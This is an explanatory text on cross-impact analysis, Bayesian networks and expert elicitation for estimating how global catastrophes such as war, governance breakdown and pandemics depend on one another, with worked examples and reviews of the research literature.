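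In 1968, Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program. They tested it on a past decision, the deployment of the Minuteman missile, and on the future of transport, according to Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. The program started from an initial probability for each event and a cross-impact matrix of judgements about how the events affect each other. It then did the following:

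1. Pick an undecided event at random.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. The event happens if the number is below its current probability.
3. If it happens, adjust the probabilities of the other events.
4. Repeat until every event has an outcome.
5. Start again from the initial probabilities, run the whole process a thousand times, and count how often each event happens.

Gordon and Hayward departed from the random order where one event clearly had to come before another. For step 3, they used the rule

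new probability = p ± s × p × (1 − p)

where s is between 0 and 1. It is larger for stronger effects, and for triggers that happen early enough to leave more of the period to run. The rule never gives a probability outside the range from 0 to 1, but it limits how much one event can matter. Even the strongest trigger can only raise a probability of 0.20 to 0.36. Schindler reports that Selwyn Enzer, another developer of the method, criticised this limit and replaced the rule with one based on odds.

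### Multiplying odds instead of probabilities

An expert may find it natural to say that a war would make some other event four times as likely. If that event has a probability of 0.3, multiplying by 4 gives 1.2, which is impossible. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and they have no upper limit. A modeller can therefore multiply the odds by 4 and convert the result back:

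- The initial odds are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43.
- Four times that is 1.71.
- The new probability is 1.71 / (1 + 1.71) = 0.63.

With an odds multiplier of 20, the event that Gordon and Hayward's rule could raise only from 0.20 to 0.36 would reach 0.83.

When a rare event has only one trigger, multiplying its probability gives almost the same result as multiplying its odds. With a multiplier of 4, a probability of 0.01 rises to 0.04 by the first method and 0.039 by the second. The gap grows with more triggers. After three triggers, each with a multiplier of 4, the probability is 0.64 by the first method and 0.39 by the second. A fourth would bring the first method's result to 2.56, which is not a valid probability.

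The modeller has to tell the experts whether they are choosing a multiplier for the odds or the probability, since the odds multiplier here only about doubles the probability, from 0.3 to 0.63. Even with an odds multiplier, the experts' judgements can contradict each other. Suppose the trigger has a probability of 0.5 and 0.3 is the second event's overall probability, with the trigger already taken into account. The two events would then occur together with probability 0.5 × 0.63, or about 0.32, which is impossible because the second event's overall probability is only 0.3.

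According to Gordon, the initial probability can mean two things. An expert may judge each event as if none of the others had happened, and the simulation is then supposed to change the probabilities. Or the expert may already have allowed for the other events, and the simulation should then return roughly the same probabilities. In the second case, the simulation must adjust the probabilities both when an event happens and when it doesn't. The 1968 program made no adjustment when an event failed to happen, so a matrix of mostly harmful links would make every catastrophe look more likely.

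### Judgements that fit no distribution

Gordon also gives limits for each conditional probability when the initial probabilities are overall probabilities. These limits follow from the bounds on joint probability. For example, if two events have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, the probability of the first given the second must lie between 0.17 and 0.83.

Two answers can each satisfy these limits and still contradict each other, as in Gordon's own example about the chemical industry. The probability that computers take over much chemical research is 0.25, and the probability of declining returns on conventional research is 0.20. If returns decline, the probability of computerised research rises to 0.50. If research becomes computerised, the probability of declining returns falls to 0.05. Both conditional probabilities are within the limits, but the first implies that the two events occur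 together with probability 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, and the second implies 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125.

Both statements are reasonable as claims about causes, because poor returns push companies towards computers, which then improve the returns. The two statements conflict only if we read them as conditional probabilities for a single period. Schindler quotes Mitchell and Tydeman, who found that people often took the question to mean "if A happened first". Enzer and a colleague thought that the early methods blurred the distinction between correlation and causality and did not really represent the order of events in time.

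The random order of events causes a further problem. When Gordon made computerised research certain and reran the simulation, the probability of declining returns fell to 0.13, although the expert's answer was 0.05. This is probably because, in around half the runs, the program determined whether returns declined before computerised research could have any effect. The result would then be close to 0.125, the average of the initial probability of 0.20 and the expert's 0.05. In Gordon's other test, which makes government intervention certain, every result is also close to halfway between the initial probability and the expert's answer.

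In the four-event example, simulating the events in random order would weaken the link between war and governance breakdown. If war affects governance but governance does not affect war, the two occur together with probability 0.07 in runs where war is simulated first and 0.04 in the others, the same as if they were independent. The average is 0.055, so the simulation would lose half of the increase due to the link. A Bayesian network avoids this because causes are always simulated before their effects.

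Jackson and Lawton (1976) wrote the best-known early critique of the method's probabilities, *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*. They set out the conditions that judgements must jointly meet to be admissible, and gave bounds on joint occurrence that could replace the simulation. They concluded that the method's many probability problems ruled out its use as a quantitative technique as it then stood, but they still recommended it for promoting discussion and accepted some of its results as a rough guide. Helmer (1977), in *Problems in futures research*, offered an explicitly causal version to answer the criticism of versions based on correlation.

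Jackson and Lawton's verdict seems right for the simulations, whose output looks far more precise than the judgements behind it. The method is still useful for discussion, because a contradiction like the one above makes people say what they had in mind. But it is tedious, since ten events require 90 judgements and forty require 1,560. Gordon warns that participants may well fall asleep before they finish, and concedes that nobody had shown conditional probabilities to be more accurate than direct estimates. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) still includes the method among ten techniques for assessing catastrophic risks from AI, but only as "encouraged", a weaker recommendation than it gives most of the others.

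### Fitting one distribution to conflicting judgements

*A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) defines the cross-impact multiplier of two outcomes as P(A | B) / P(A), which is the lift. Lift is the same in both directions, so experts need to give only half as many judgements. When experts contradict themselves, the method finds the joint distribution closest to their judgements.

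If two outcomes have probabilities p and q, a multiplier of C implies a joint probability of C × p × q. The method assigns a probability to every combination of outcomes, called a scenario. It keeps the marginal probabilities exactly as the experts gave them and minimises the sum of the squared differences between the model's joint probabilities and those the multipliers imply.

Suppose experts give war and governance breakdown a multiplier of 5, governance breakdown and the pandemic 3, and war and the pandemic 1. The first number means that war and governance breakdown always occur together, since each has a probability of 0.20. The other two must then be equal, and they aren't. Fitting all three multipliers at once spreads the error evenly over the joint probabilities:

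| Multipliers | War and governance | Governance and pandemic | War and pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the experts | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Fitted all at once | 4.67 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| Fitted in steps, pandemic last | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Fitted in steps, war last | 4.5 | 3 | 2 |

The last two rows follow the procedure that Roponen and Salo recommend for larger problems. It starts with one event, fits the second to it, then fits the third to those two, and so on. Each step leaves the earlier results unchanged, so the judgements about the first events carry more weight. They advise starting with the events that later ones don't affect. When they took consistent multipliers from ten randomly generated distributions and fitted them in different orders, the results differed only slightly. The table shows that the order can matter more when the experts' multipliers are inconsistent.

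Even consistent multipliers usually leave many distributions possible, because multipliers for pairs of events don't determine the probability that three events occur together. Roponen and Salo's program starts from equal conditional probabilities and tends to end near an even spread. That is a reasonable default, but the experts haven't chosen it. A later section shows how to find the full range of answers that their judgements allow.

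Experts can also judge that two events are independent once they know whether a third event has occurred. These judgments shorten the list of questions and provide the diagram for a Bayesian network. The fitted probabilities fill in the network's tables.

Roponen and Salo tried the method on the future of 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces. Experts from the military and the research community chose eleven factors, such as printing costs and access to design files, and gave each three possible outcomes for 2035, making 177,147 scenarios. The experts rated pairs of outcomes from −3 to 3, and the modellers converted these ratings to multipliers of 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Building the distribution took 3.9 seconds on a laptop, whereas fitting everything at once ran out of memory on problems with tens of thousands of scenarios. In the resulting distribution, there was a 41% chance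 that printed spare parts would have no great role in either peace or crisis.

The ratings contained the expected contradictions. In one case, an outcome preserved or raised the probability of all three possible levels of printing costs, which is impossible because only one level can occur. Plain multipliers also bring back the problem of probabilities above 1. The experts gave a 0.9 probability to Finnish law treating 3D printing like other manufacturing, so even the mildest positive rating for that outcome would imply a probability of 1.35. The fitting step always turns such ratings into valid probabilities, but a modeller should check how much it changed them.

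Unlike repeated random runs, the method gives the same answer every time and assigns a probability to the rarest scenarios without millions of runs. It is therefore better suited to combinations of catastrophes, provided that the experts' multipliers are meaningful.

### Consistent scenarios without probabilities

Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, uses expert ratings instead of probabilities. Experts rate how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders every outcome of the other factors, usually from −3 to 3. For a given scenario, the analyst adds up the ratings of how its outcomes affect each possible outcome of each factor. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no other outcome has a higher total than the one in the scenario.

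For example, relations between great powers may be friendly or hostile, and international governance may work or fail. If hostile relations and failed governance promote each other, and friendly relations and working governance do too, two of the four scenarios are consistent. These are friendly relations with working governance and hostile relations with failed governance. In the other two, each factor pushes the other towards a different outcome.

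Now suppose hostility frightens governments into repairing their institutions, working institutions make relations friendly, friendly relations lead governments to neglect their institutions, and failed institutions bring back hostility. No scenario is consistent, because each one contains pressure to change. The method reveals a cycle, which an analyst may want to know about, but it produces no scenario to plan for.

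Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, give a similar example with no consistent scenario, and cite another in which only 3 of 324 are consistent. They object to using the method for safety decisions, such as approving a nuclear waste repository, because the analysis may omit the risk from all the other scenarios. An analyst can add dangerous scenarios by hand, but the method gives them no way to tell when the list is long enough.

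This objection is very strong for joint catastrophes. The ratings don't measure how likely a consistent scenario is, and a brief coincidence of war and pandemic can kill millions even if the combination is inconsistent and soon changes. The method is more useful for finding conditions that could sustain themselves for a long time. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* applies it this way, treating each global system as a factor and looking for possible stable futures. Such a search could help identify which kinds of stressed world to include in a probabilistic model, but the model's probabilities would have to come from elsewhere.

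### Feedback needs time steps

A Bayesian network can't contain a loop because its tables might no longer give a valid distribution. Suppose war and governance breakdown each make the other more likely. Each has a probability of 0.35 if the other happens and 0.1625 if it doesn't. Multiplying the table entries gives 0.1225 for both events, 0.1056 for each one alone and 0.7014 for neither, which add up to 1.035 instead of 1.

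As with causal diagrams, the solution is to make a separate copy of the events for each period and draw arrows only from one period to the next. Suppose war and governance breakdown each have a 0.05 chance of occurring in a given decade, rising to 0.40 if the other occurred in the decade before. A war in the first decade raises the probability of breakdown in the second to 0.40. The probability of war in the third is then 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.19, compared with about 0.07 if the first decade had been peaceful. Without the arrow from governance to war, the probability of war in the third decade would be 0.05 in both cases.

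The modeller can use the same tables for every decade, so feedback adds few extra numbers. But with ten-year steps, a war can't affect governance until the next decade, even if institutions would collapse within months. Shorter steps fix this but require experts to estimate monthly or yearly probabilities and how long each effect lasts. A later section describes a network of global risks with monthly steps and parameters fitted to a record of events.

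Time steps also let a model include warning time. After a war begins, governments may have several years to protect the institutions it threatens. In a model with a shared shock, both events start at once, so nobody has time to respond.

### Trigger or common cause

The same joint probabilities can come from quite different causes. In the network above, war and governance breakdown each have a probability of 0.20 and occur together with probability 0.07. The stressed-period model gives exactly the same numbers, with no arrow between the two events. So does a network in which breakdown triggers war. No amount of data on whether the two events occur together could distinguish these models, but they disagree about what would happen if a policy prevented every war:

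| Cause of the link | Breakdown, if no war happens to occur | Breakdown, if a policy prevents war |
|---|---|---|
| War triggers breakdown | 0.1625 | 0.1625 |
| Breakdown triggers war | 0.1625 | 0.20 |
| A stressed period causes both | 0.1625 | 0.20 |

In all three models, learning that the fifty years passed without a war lowers the estimated probability of breakdown. In the model where a stressed period causes both events, peace lowers the estimate because it is evidence that the period was calm. If a policy prevents war without reducing the stress, the peace is not evidence of calm, and the institutions are as likely to break down as they were before the policy.

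Whether one event triggers another or both have a common cause matters more when the link between them is stronger. If two events each have a probability of 0.01 and occur together with probability 0.005, preventing the first would roughly halve the risk of the second if the first triggers the second, but would not change that risk if both have a common cause.

How a policy prevents war also matters. Deterrence might stop the fighting without easing the rivalry behind it, and the table shows this case. A settlement that removed the stress would lower the probabilities of war and breakdown to 0.10 each. Preventing every war would not lower the probability of breakdown that far, even if war were a trigger.

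The order of events gives some evidence about the cause. If war triggers breakdown, other causes would still produce both events with probability 0.0325, and we can assume that either event is equally likely to come first in those cases. The remaining 0.0375 comes from the trigger, always with the war first. War would therefore come first in about 77% of the futures with both events, compared with half if a stressed period caused both and neither tended to come earlier. But stress might start wars faster than it destroys institutions, which would produce the same pattern as a trigger. With only a few historical cases, the order can't show which explanation is right, and the modeller has to rely on knowledge of how wars damage institutions.

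An association between events is not enough to justify advice about what to do. Roponen and Salo found that printed spare parts have almost no chance of becoming important if the Finnish forces have very limited access to design files. They therefore suggest that the forces start collecting files soon if they want to print parts. The advice is sensible because nobody can print a part without a design. The multipliers alone would not justify it, since they would be the same if a large budget led to both the files and the printing.

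## Asking experts how strongly events are linked

The models in the last two sections all need numbers for the strength of their links, and these usually come from experts. The wording of a question can greatly change the experts' answers.

*Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018) adapts the standard procedure for eliciting single probabilities to questions about dependence. An analyst prepares the session, a facilitator runs it, and the analyst works with the answers afterwards. The experts know the subject but may have little training in statistics.

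### Before the first question

The analyst first sets the time window and defines each event precisely enough that the experts could later agree on whether it had happened. An expert who counts only a breakdown of governance during a war will give a lower probability than one who also counts a breakdown thirty years later.

The analyst next gives every expert the same marginal probabilities, taken from records if possible and otherwise from a separate elicitation. Suppose two experts both say that governance would break down with probability 0.35 if there were a war. One thinks that breakdown has an overall probability of 0.10, so war makes it 3.5 times as likely. The other thinks the overall probability is also 0.35, so the events are independent. Averaging their identical answers would hide their disagreement about whether the events are linked. Werner and colleagues also warn that experts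 may refuse to judge dependence at all without shared marginals.

Experts tire if one session covers both individual events and the dependence between them, but a second session costs more, and some experts may be unavailable for it. Werner's doctoral thesis, *Structured Expert Judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling of uncertainty* (2018), describes a study of antibiotic resistance that separated the two tasks. A colleague had already elicited future resistance rates for individual drugs, and the later session dealt only with the dependence between those rates.

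Training covers what the question means and the mistakes people commonly make in answering it. Some statistics textbooks describe independence as one variable having no effect on another, which many readers take as a statement about causes. Werner and colleagues suggest adding computer simulations to the usual practice questions, because simulations have helped students understand correlation and conditional probability. They caution that experts may learn differently from students.

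Before the experts give any numbers, the facilitator asks them how a war could damage governance, what else could damage it, and what might protect it. People tend to know more than first comes to mind, and they leave many assumptions unstated. The psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth describe a hammer that hits a watch and breaks the glass. Most people would blame the hammer, but if the blow were part of a routine test in a watch factory, they would be more likely to blame a defect in the glass. Similarly, two experts who agree about what wars do to institutions may still give different probabilities, because one imagines a war in a tense, rearming world and the other a sudden war in a calm one.

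The facilitator can diagram the reasons with the whole group, but one forceful expert may then dictate the result. Asking each expert for a separate diagram avoids this. Werner also develops a method for mapping scenarios at this stage and illustrates it with risks to British universities.

### Five ways to ask about a pair

Suppose an expert believes that war and governance breakdown, each with a marginal probability of 0.20, occur together with probability 0.07. The number the expert should give depends on the form of the question:

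| Form | Sample question | Answer | Needs repeated cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | "Suppose a great-power war begins in the next fifty years. What is the probability that international governance breaks down in the same fifty years?" | 0.35 | No |
| Joint probability | "Out of 1,000 equally plausible versions of the next fifty years, how many contain both a war and a breakdown?" | 70 | No |
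| Concordance | "Pick two countries at random. What is the probability that the one with more years of war also has the weaker institutions?" | None for a single pair of events | Yes |
| Direct correlation | "On a scale from −1 to 1, what is the correlation between war and governance breakdown?" | 0.19 | Not strictly |
| Verbal scale | "Is the dependence between them zero, low, medium, high or complete?" | Medium | No |

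The analyst multiplies the conditional answer by the probability of war to get the joint probability, which gives 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07. Werner and colleagues reviewed 53 publications with case studies and found that experts were most often asked for conditional probabilities, partly because Bayesian networks use them directly. The usual question is about quantities, such as how likely one cost is to exceed its median if another cost exceeds its own. A war either happens or doesn't, so it has no useful median, and the analyst has to ask about the event itself.

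A conditional question also involves larger probabilities, which are easier to judge. If two events each have a probability of 0.01 and a joint probability of 0.00108, the probability of one given the other is 0.108. Many people could say whether something is closer to 1% or 10%, but few have a feeling for the difference between 0.0001 and 0.001.

The joint question in the table asks for a number of futures because people seem to handle frequencies better than probabilities, at least when they judge one event at a time. This format also makes it easier to see that the answer can't exceed 200, since only 200 of the 1,000 futures contain a war.

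A concordance question compares two cases from a population. For example, if we pick two men at random, what is the probability that the taller one is also heavier? An answer of 0.5 indicates no association. An answer of P corresponds to a Kendall's tau (a correlation based on ranks) of 2P − 1.

This form of question doesn't suit unique events, because there will be only one next fifty years. Experts could compare countries instead, but their answer would describe national wars and national institutions, and the modeller would have to argue that the global events are linked in a similar way. Imagining a population of futures wouldn't help much either, because two futures drawn at random would agree on whether there is a war 68% of the time, and the question has no answer for pairs that agree.

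Asking experts how likely the events are to match, meaning that both happen or neither does, works badly for catastrophes because nearly all the matches are futures with neither event. For the pair with probabilities of 0.01, the probability of a match is 0.980 if they are independent and 0.982 if dependence makes the joint probability almost eleven times as high, a difference too small for any expert to judge. The statistician William Kruskal recommended a version of this question for quantities, which asks whether both will fall on the same side of their medians.

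If the expert gives an ordinary correlation ρ, the joint probability is

p × q + ρ × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

For war and governance breakdown, the probability that both happen is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so a correlation of 0.3 would give 0.088. The analyst has to say which correlation they mean, because 0.3 between the scores in the common factor model would give only 0.066. A correlation can describe a pair of unique events, but people learn what 0.3 looks like from scatterplots of repeated cases, so the experts may not know what it means for war.

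### Verbal scales

The verbal scale in the table comes from human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make mistakes in operating complex equipment. Swain and Guttmann introduced it in 1983 as part of their Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. An analyst chooses a word for the dependence between errors in two tasks, A and B, and the word determines a number K in the formula

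P(B | A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1)

The probability of the second error then depends on the word and on how likely that error is overall:

| Dependence | K | P(B) = 0.1 | P(B) = 0.01 | P(B) = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High | 1 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.5005 |
| Medium | 6 | 0.23 | 0.151 | 0.144 |
| Low | 19 | 0.145 | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| Zero | Infinite | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

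The formula works as if, once A has happened, B had a 1 / (K + 1) chance of following automatically and, if it did not, still had its usual probability. With "low" dependence, the chance of B following automatically is 1 in 20. This makes an error with probability 0.1 about one and a half times as likely, but an error with probability 0.001 about fifty times as likely. That may be right for a technician who misreads one gauge and then misreads the next. But few experts who choose "low" for two rare catastrophes would mean that one makes the other fifty times as likely.

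The joint probability also depends on which event the formula starts from. If an expert calls the dependence between war and an engineered pandemic low, the formula gives a pandemic probability of 0.145 after a war, and a joint probability of 0.029. Starting from the pandemic, it gives a war probability of 0.24 and a joint probability of 0.024. This is a problem because catastrophes, unlike tasks in a control room, often have no natural order. The formula also has no dependence level that gives a lift below 1.

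Other verbal scales use different conversions. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) used a seven-point scale from very strong negative to very strong positive, with 4 for no relationship. A score of S means a correlation of (S − 4) / 3, so the mildest positive answer, 5, means 0.33. For two equally likely events, the human reliability scale's "low" means a correlation of 0.05 and "medium" 0.14. If two events each have a probability of 0.01 and their correlation is 0.33, each has a 34% chance of happening if the other does. Analysts who use verbal scales should therefore show the experts the resulting probabilities before accepting their answers.

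### Building the answer from causes

Experts may be able to judge the parts of a link even when they can't judge it directly. Arbenz and Canestraro (2012) developed a method for insurers who need to know, given an extreme loss in one line of business, the probability of an extreme loss in another. The experts list everything that could cause the first loss. For each cause, they estimate how likely it is to be present if that loss occurs, and how likely the second loss is if that cause is present. The analyst multiplies the two numbers for each cause and adds the products.

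To find the probability of war given governance breakdown, the experts might give these invented answers:

| Cause of breakdown | Probability of this cause, given breakdown | Probability of war, given this cause | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe great-power rivalry | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Economic collapse | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.35 |

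Rivalry provides most of the link in this table, so experts who disagree about the total can see where to concentrate.

The sum is correct only if each breakdown falls under exactly one cause. If rivalry and economic collapse often occur together and the experts count those cases under both, the middle column will add up to more than 1 and the result will usually be too high. The method also assumes that the breakdown has no effect on war once we know its cause. If broken institutions raise the probability of war during severe rivalry from 0.50 to 0.60, the total should be 0.41. The analyst can fix this by asking the experts for the probability of war given both the cause and the breakdown, but that brings back some of the difficulty the method was meant to remove.

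Arbenz and Canestraro's experts were actuaries, who reportedly found the questions easy, though that doesn't mean their answers were accurate. Actuaries have also seen many large losses, whereas nobody has seen many breakdowns of international governance, so filling in the middle column may be almost as hard as answering the original question.

### Working back from an easier judgement

Some of the inputs a model needs are not meaningful to subject experts. In nuclear safety studies, experts refused to estimate the coefficients describing how material moved from one place to another. Analysts responded with probabilistic inversion, in which experts estimate something the model predicts and analysts then find the inputs that would produce those estimates.

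Kraan and Bedford (2005) studied how far a plume of material spreads sideways as the wind carries it. The spread at distance x was A × x^B, and nobody had a view on how the uncertain values of A and B were related. The experts instead gave their uncertainty about the plume's width at several distances, and the analysts looked for a joint distribution of A and B that reproduced those answers.

A simple version for catastrophes would start from the common factor model. Few experts could choose its coupling strength r, but they might have a view on the probability that at least one of the four events happens:

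| At least one event | Implied r | All four events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.597 | 0 | 0.0012 |
| 0.504 | 0.34 | 0.014 |
| 0.460 | 0.50 | 0.027 |

If an expert is torn equally between 0.504 and 0.460, the analyst would assign equal probabilities to r values of 0.34 and 0.50. If the expert answered 0.62, no value of r would fit, because dependence in this model can only lower the probability that at least one event occurs. The expert would have to reconsider the answer, or the analyst would have to change the model. In models with more inputs, many distributions may fit the answers equally well. Analysts then need a rule for choosing one, such as picking the distribution that adds the least information beyond the answers.

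The table shows a weakness of working back from this judgement. Lowering the answer by less than 0.05 almost doubles the probability of all four events, and few experts could defend 0.460 over 0.504. Asking for the probability of at least three events would reveal more about dependence, but that probability is much harder to judge. Inversion helps most when experts have experience of an output that depends strongly on the unknown input, as they did with plumes.

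### Tests on questions with known answers

Researchers can't check a judgement about war and governance breakdown, so they compare the question forms on quantities whose relationship they can measure. Werner and colleagues review the results. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler worked with MBA students who had some basic statistical training. The students judged the dependence between familiar pairs, such as height and weight, two stocks, or a stock and its market index. The researchers then compared six methods for accuracy against real data and for coherence, meaning whether the answers were mathematically possible:

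| Question form | Accuracy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct correlation | Better than the other forms | Better than the other forms |
| Verbal scale | Good | Good |
| Concordance | Reasonable | Rarely incoherent |
| Conditional probability | Fourth of six | Among the worst |
| Joint probability | Worst | Often outside the possible range |

Zagorecki and Druzdzel (2004) invented a relationship so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Three causes affected whether an unknown type of rock showed anti-gravity. In a small simulation, participants set the strength of each cause and watched what happened. They then estimated the probabilities directly and with two versions of the noisy-OR formula from the previous section. Estimates from the version with a background term for unlisted causes were closest to the observed frequencies, and the direct estimates were furthest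 away. The results support asking about one cause at a time, at least where the causes don't reinforce each other.

Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2013) used a subject closer to real risk analysis, asking 14 experts trained in statistics about sulphur dioxide emissions and airborne fine particles in Alabama. The experts worked in two groups, with different question forms and two versions of a diagram of the relationships. On the first version, direct estimates of rank correlation had the smallest average error across individual answers, and the three most accurate experts had all used them. But when the researchers averaged performance by method and version, conditional probabilities did better. They drew no firm conclusion because the difference between the diagrams might have affected the results.

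These tasks involved familiar quantities or small simulations. None required people to judge the link between rare events that had never occurred together. Two students who disagree about how strongly height and weight are linked can both picture hundreds of people. According to Werner and colleagues, weather forecasters have learned to judge correlations well, but they get frequent feedback. Other researchers found that even trained statisticians had trouble estimating correlations from scatterplots.

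The ranking in the experiments is a poor guide for catastrophes, because concordance questions need a population and both correlations and the seven-point scale behave strangely for rare events. Students did badly with conditional and joint probabilities, but these have a clear meaning for a unique event, so it is more practical to make them easier to use. Moskowitz and Sarin (1983) found that conditional judgements improved greatly when people could see a table of joint probabilities. For war and governance breakdown, the table would show 70 futures with both events, 130 with only a war, 130 with only a breakdown and 670 with neither. Experts who changed one number would see the other three change.

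### Mistakes to expect

People often confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. In the stressed-period model, the probability of a pandemic given a war is 0.175, and the probability of a war given a pandemic is 0.35. An expert who was asked for the first but gave the second would double the estimated joint probability. The ratio between the two conditional probabilities equals the ratio between the events' marginal probabilities, so the mistake has no effect when the events are equally likely but produces an error of a factor of 100 when one is a hundred times rarer than the other.

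Doctors make the same mistake when they confuse the probability of a positive X-ray given cancer with the probability of cancer given a positive X-ray. Werner and colleagues describe several possible reasons. The two cases may be so similar that the questions feel the same. People with the disease may also come to mind more easily than everyone with a positive test. The order of events can mislead too, because the disease starts before the test but the doctor sees the test result first.

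Causal stories make conditional probabilities seem higher. Tversky and Kahneman (1980) asked people to compare the probability that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does with the probability that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. Seventy-five people correctly answered that the two were equal, but 69 thought the first was higher and only 21 thought the second was. Some of them may have misunderstood the wording. Even so, a facilitator should be wary when experts can easily explain how war would lead to a pandemic but have never thought about how a pandemic might lead to war.

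The same kind of story can make two events together seem more likely than one of them alone. In another experiment, most people thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had more than one heart attack than to have had more than one heart attack. An expert could find "a pandemic engineered during a great-power war" more plausible than "an engineered pandemic", even though every pandemic that fits the first description also fits the second.

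People also read "and" as "and then", and give a conditional probability when asked for a joint one. This error is easy to catch when the events have a positive link, because the conditional probability is usually above the upper limit on the joint probability. For example, an answer of 0.35 for the probability of both war and breakdown exceeds the limit of 0.20. Comparing every joint answer with the marginals also reveals the mistake about heart attacks.

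Illusory correlation, the tendency to see links that the evidence doesn't support, is much harder to detect for catastrophes. Chapman and Chapman (1969) found that clinicians linked certain symptoms to personality characteristics even when the two were unrelated. The clinicians seem to have expected the link and noticed cases that fitted it. People also give too much weight to cases where both things are present and too little to cases with only one. For example, the 1918 influenza pandemic is easy to remember, and it spread during a world war. But to judge whether wars and pandemics are linked, an expert would also have to think of wars without pandemics, pandemics without wars, and long periods with neither.

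To reduce mistakes about dependence, facilitators can ask for counterexamples, invite experts from different backgrounds and word the questions as frequencies. These remedies come mostly from research on single probabilities. Werner and colleagues say more work is needed on what triggers the mistakes and how much each affects the answer.

After the first answers, the analyst shows the experts what those answers imply. An expert who gave 0.35 for breakdown after a war would learn that the probability of breakdown without a war must be 0.1625, and that 35% of the futures with a breakdown also contain a war. The analyst can also show the probability that all four events occur under each model that fits. If the expert finds any of these numbers absurd, they go back to their reasons and revise the answer. The next section explains how to find and repair sets of answers that can't all be true.

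### Scoring and combining experts

Experts can discuss their answers until they agree, but one dominant expert may decide the result. Alternatively, the analyst can take a weighted average of their answers. Studies should report which method they used, but about 37% of the case studies that Werner and colleagues reviewed did not.

The simplest way to combine experts' estimates is to weight them equally. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that when people estimated correlations directly, averaging more people's estimates reduced the error, and averaging only the best performers' estimates reduced it further. An analyst can identify the best performers by asking "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't.

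Morales-Nápoles and Worm (2013) proposed a score for answers about dependence. It is 1 minus the Hellinger distance between the expert's joint distribution and the true one, a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For two yes-or-no events, it equals

√(1 − sum of √(expert's probability × true probability))

where the sum covers the four combinations of outcomes. Suppose the true joint probability of war and governance breakdown is 0.07 and an expert thinks they are independent. The score is 0.94. An expert who misses the dependence entirely can therefore appear almost perfect, so the scores are more useful for comparing experts than for judging whether anyone is good enough.

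Werner and colleagues report a test of this score with eight experts in the Netherlands. One question took all the occasions when rain in Rotterdam lasted longer than four hours, its 95th percentile, and asked in what percentage of them the amount of rain also exceeded its own 95th percentile, 6 millimetres. Another version used the medians. The researchers converted the combined answers to rank correlations:

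| Threshold for Rotterdam | Equal weights | Weights based on scores | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.264 | 0.578 | 0.622 |
| Median | 0.326 | 0.608 | 0.622 |

Weighting by score gives far better results, but the combined scores, 0.960 and 0.979, match those of the best single expert at each threshold, so the weights probably left only one expert in the average. The same rainfall data seem to have been used to choose the experts and to judge the result, which would make a good score much easier to get. A fairer test would choose the experts on one set of questions and judge them on another.

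The best expert at the median was not the best at the 95th percentile, and the best judges of single quantities were not always the best judges of dependence. An analyst who chooses experts by how well they judge ordinary events or marginal probabilities may therefore give the most weight to the wrong people. For global catastrophes, the seed questions would have to concern related events, such as national conflicts and epidemics, and nobody knows whether skill on those would carry over. Until someone tests this, it seems safer to weight experts equally and publish each expert's answers.

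The analyst must also decide what to average. Suppose two experts agree on the marginal probabilities of the four events. One thinks the events are independent, so r is 0 in the common factor model. The other thinks they are fully nested, so r is 1. Averaging the correlations gives an r of 0.5, which describes moderate dependence that neither expert believes in. Averaging the probabilities of each combination keeps both views:

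| What the analyst averages | War and governance breakdown | All four |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations | 0.087 | 0.027 |
| Joint distributions | 0.120 | 0.051 |

Averaging the joint distributions makes more sense if one expert is right and we don't know which. It gives a higher probability that all four events happen because it keeps the possibility that they are very closely linked. Averaging the correlations makes more sense if both experts are making rough guesses at the same moderate number.

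Averaging experts' distributions can also create dependence between events that every expert considers independent. Suppose two experts agree that war and an engineered pandemic are independent within a stressed period. One gives war a probability of 0.4 and a pandemic 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The average joint probability is (0.04 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.14, but the product of the average marginals is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Uncertainty about which expert is right acts as a common factor, since learning of a war would make the more pessimistic expert more credible and so raise the estimated probability of a pandemic.

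That extra dependence is reasonable if it represents doubt about the experts, but it will appear in the model as a link between the events. If the experts have agreed on a diagram with no such link, the analyst can average the probabilities in each event's table instead, which keeps the diagram intact. Werner and colleagues accept simple averages, provided the experts' judgements about structure enter the model separately. Agreeing on the marginals first prevents the extra dependence for a single pair of events, but not for events that are independent only within a stressed period.

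### Simulated experts

Panels cost money, and experts tire of long lists of questions. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a paper not yet peer reviewed, Ross and Ross (2026) replace the panel with a language model. They used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to play five experts on Germany's energy transition, with specialities from climate policy to public acceptance. They instructed the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but required them to reach one agreed answer on each item.

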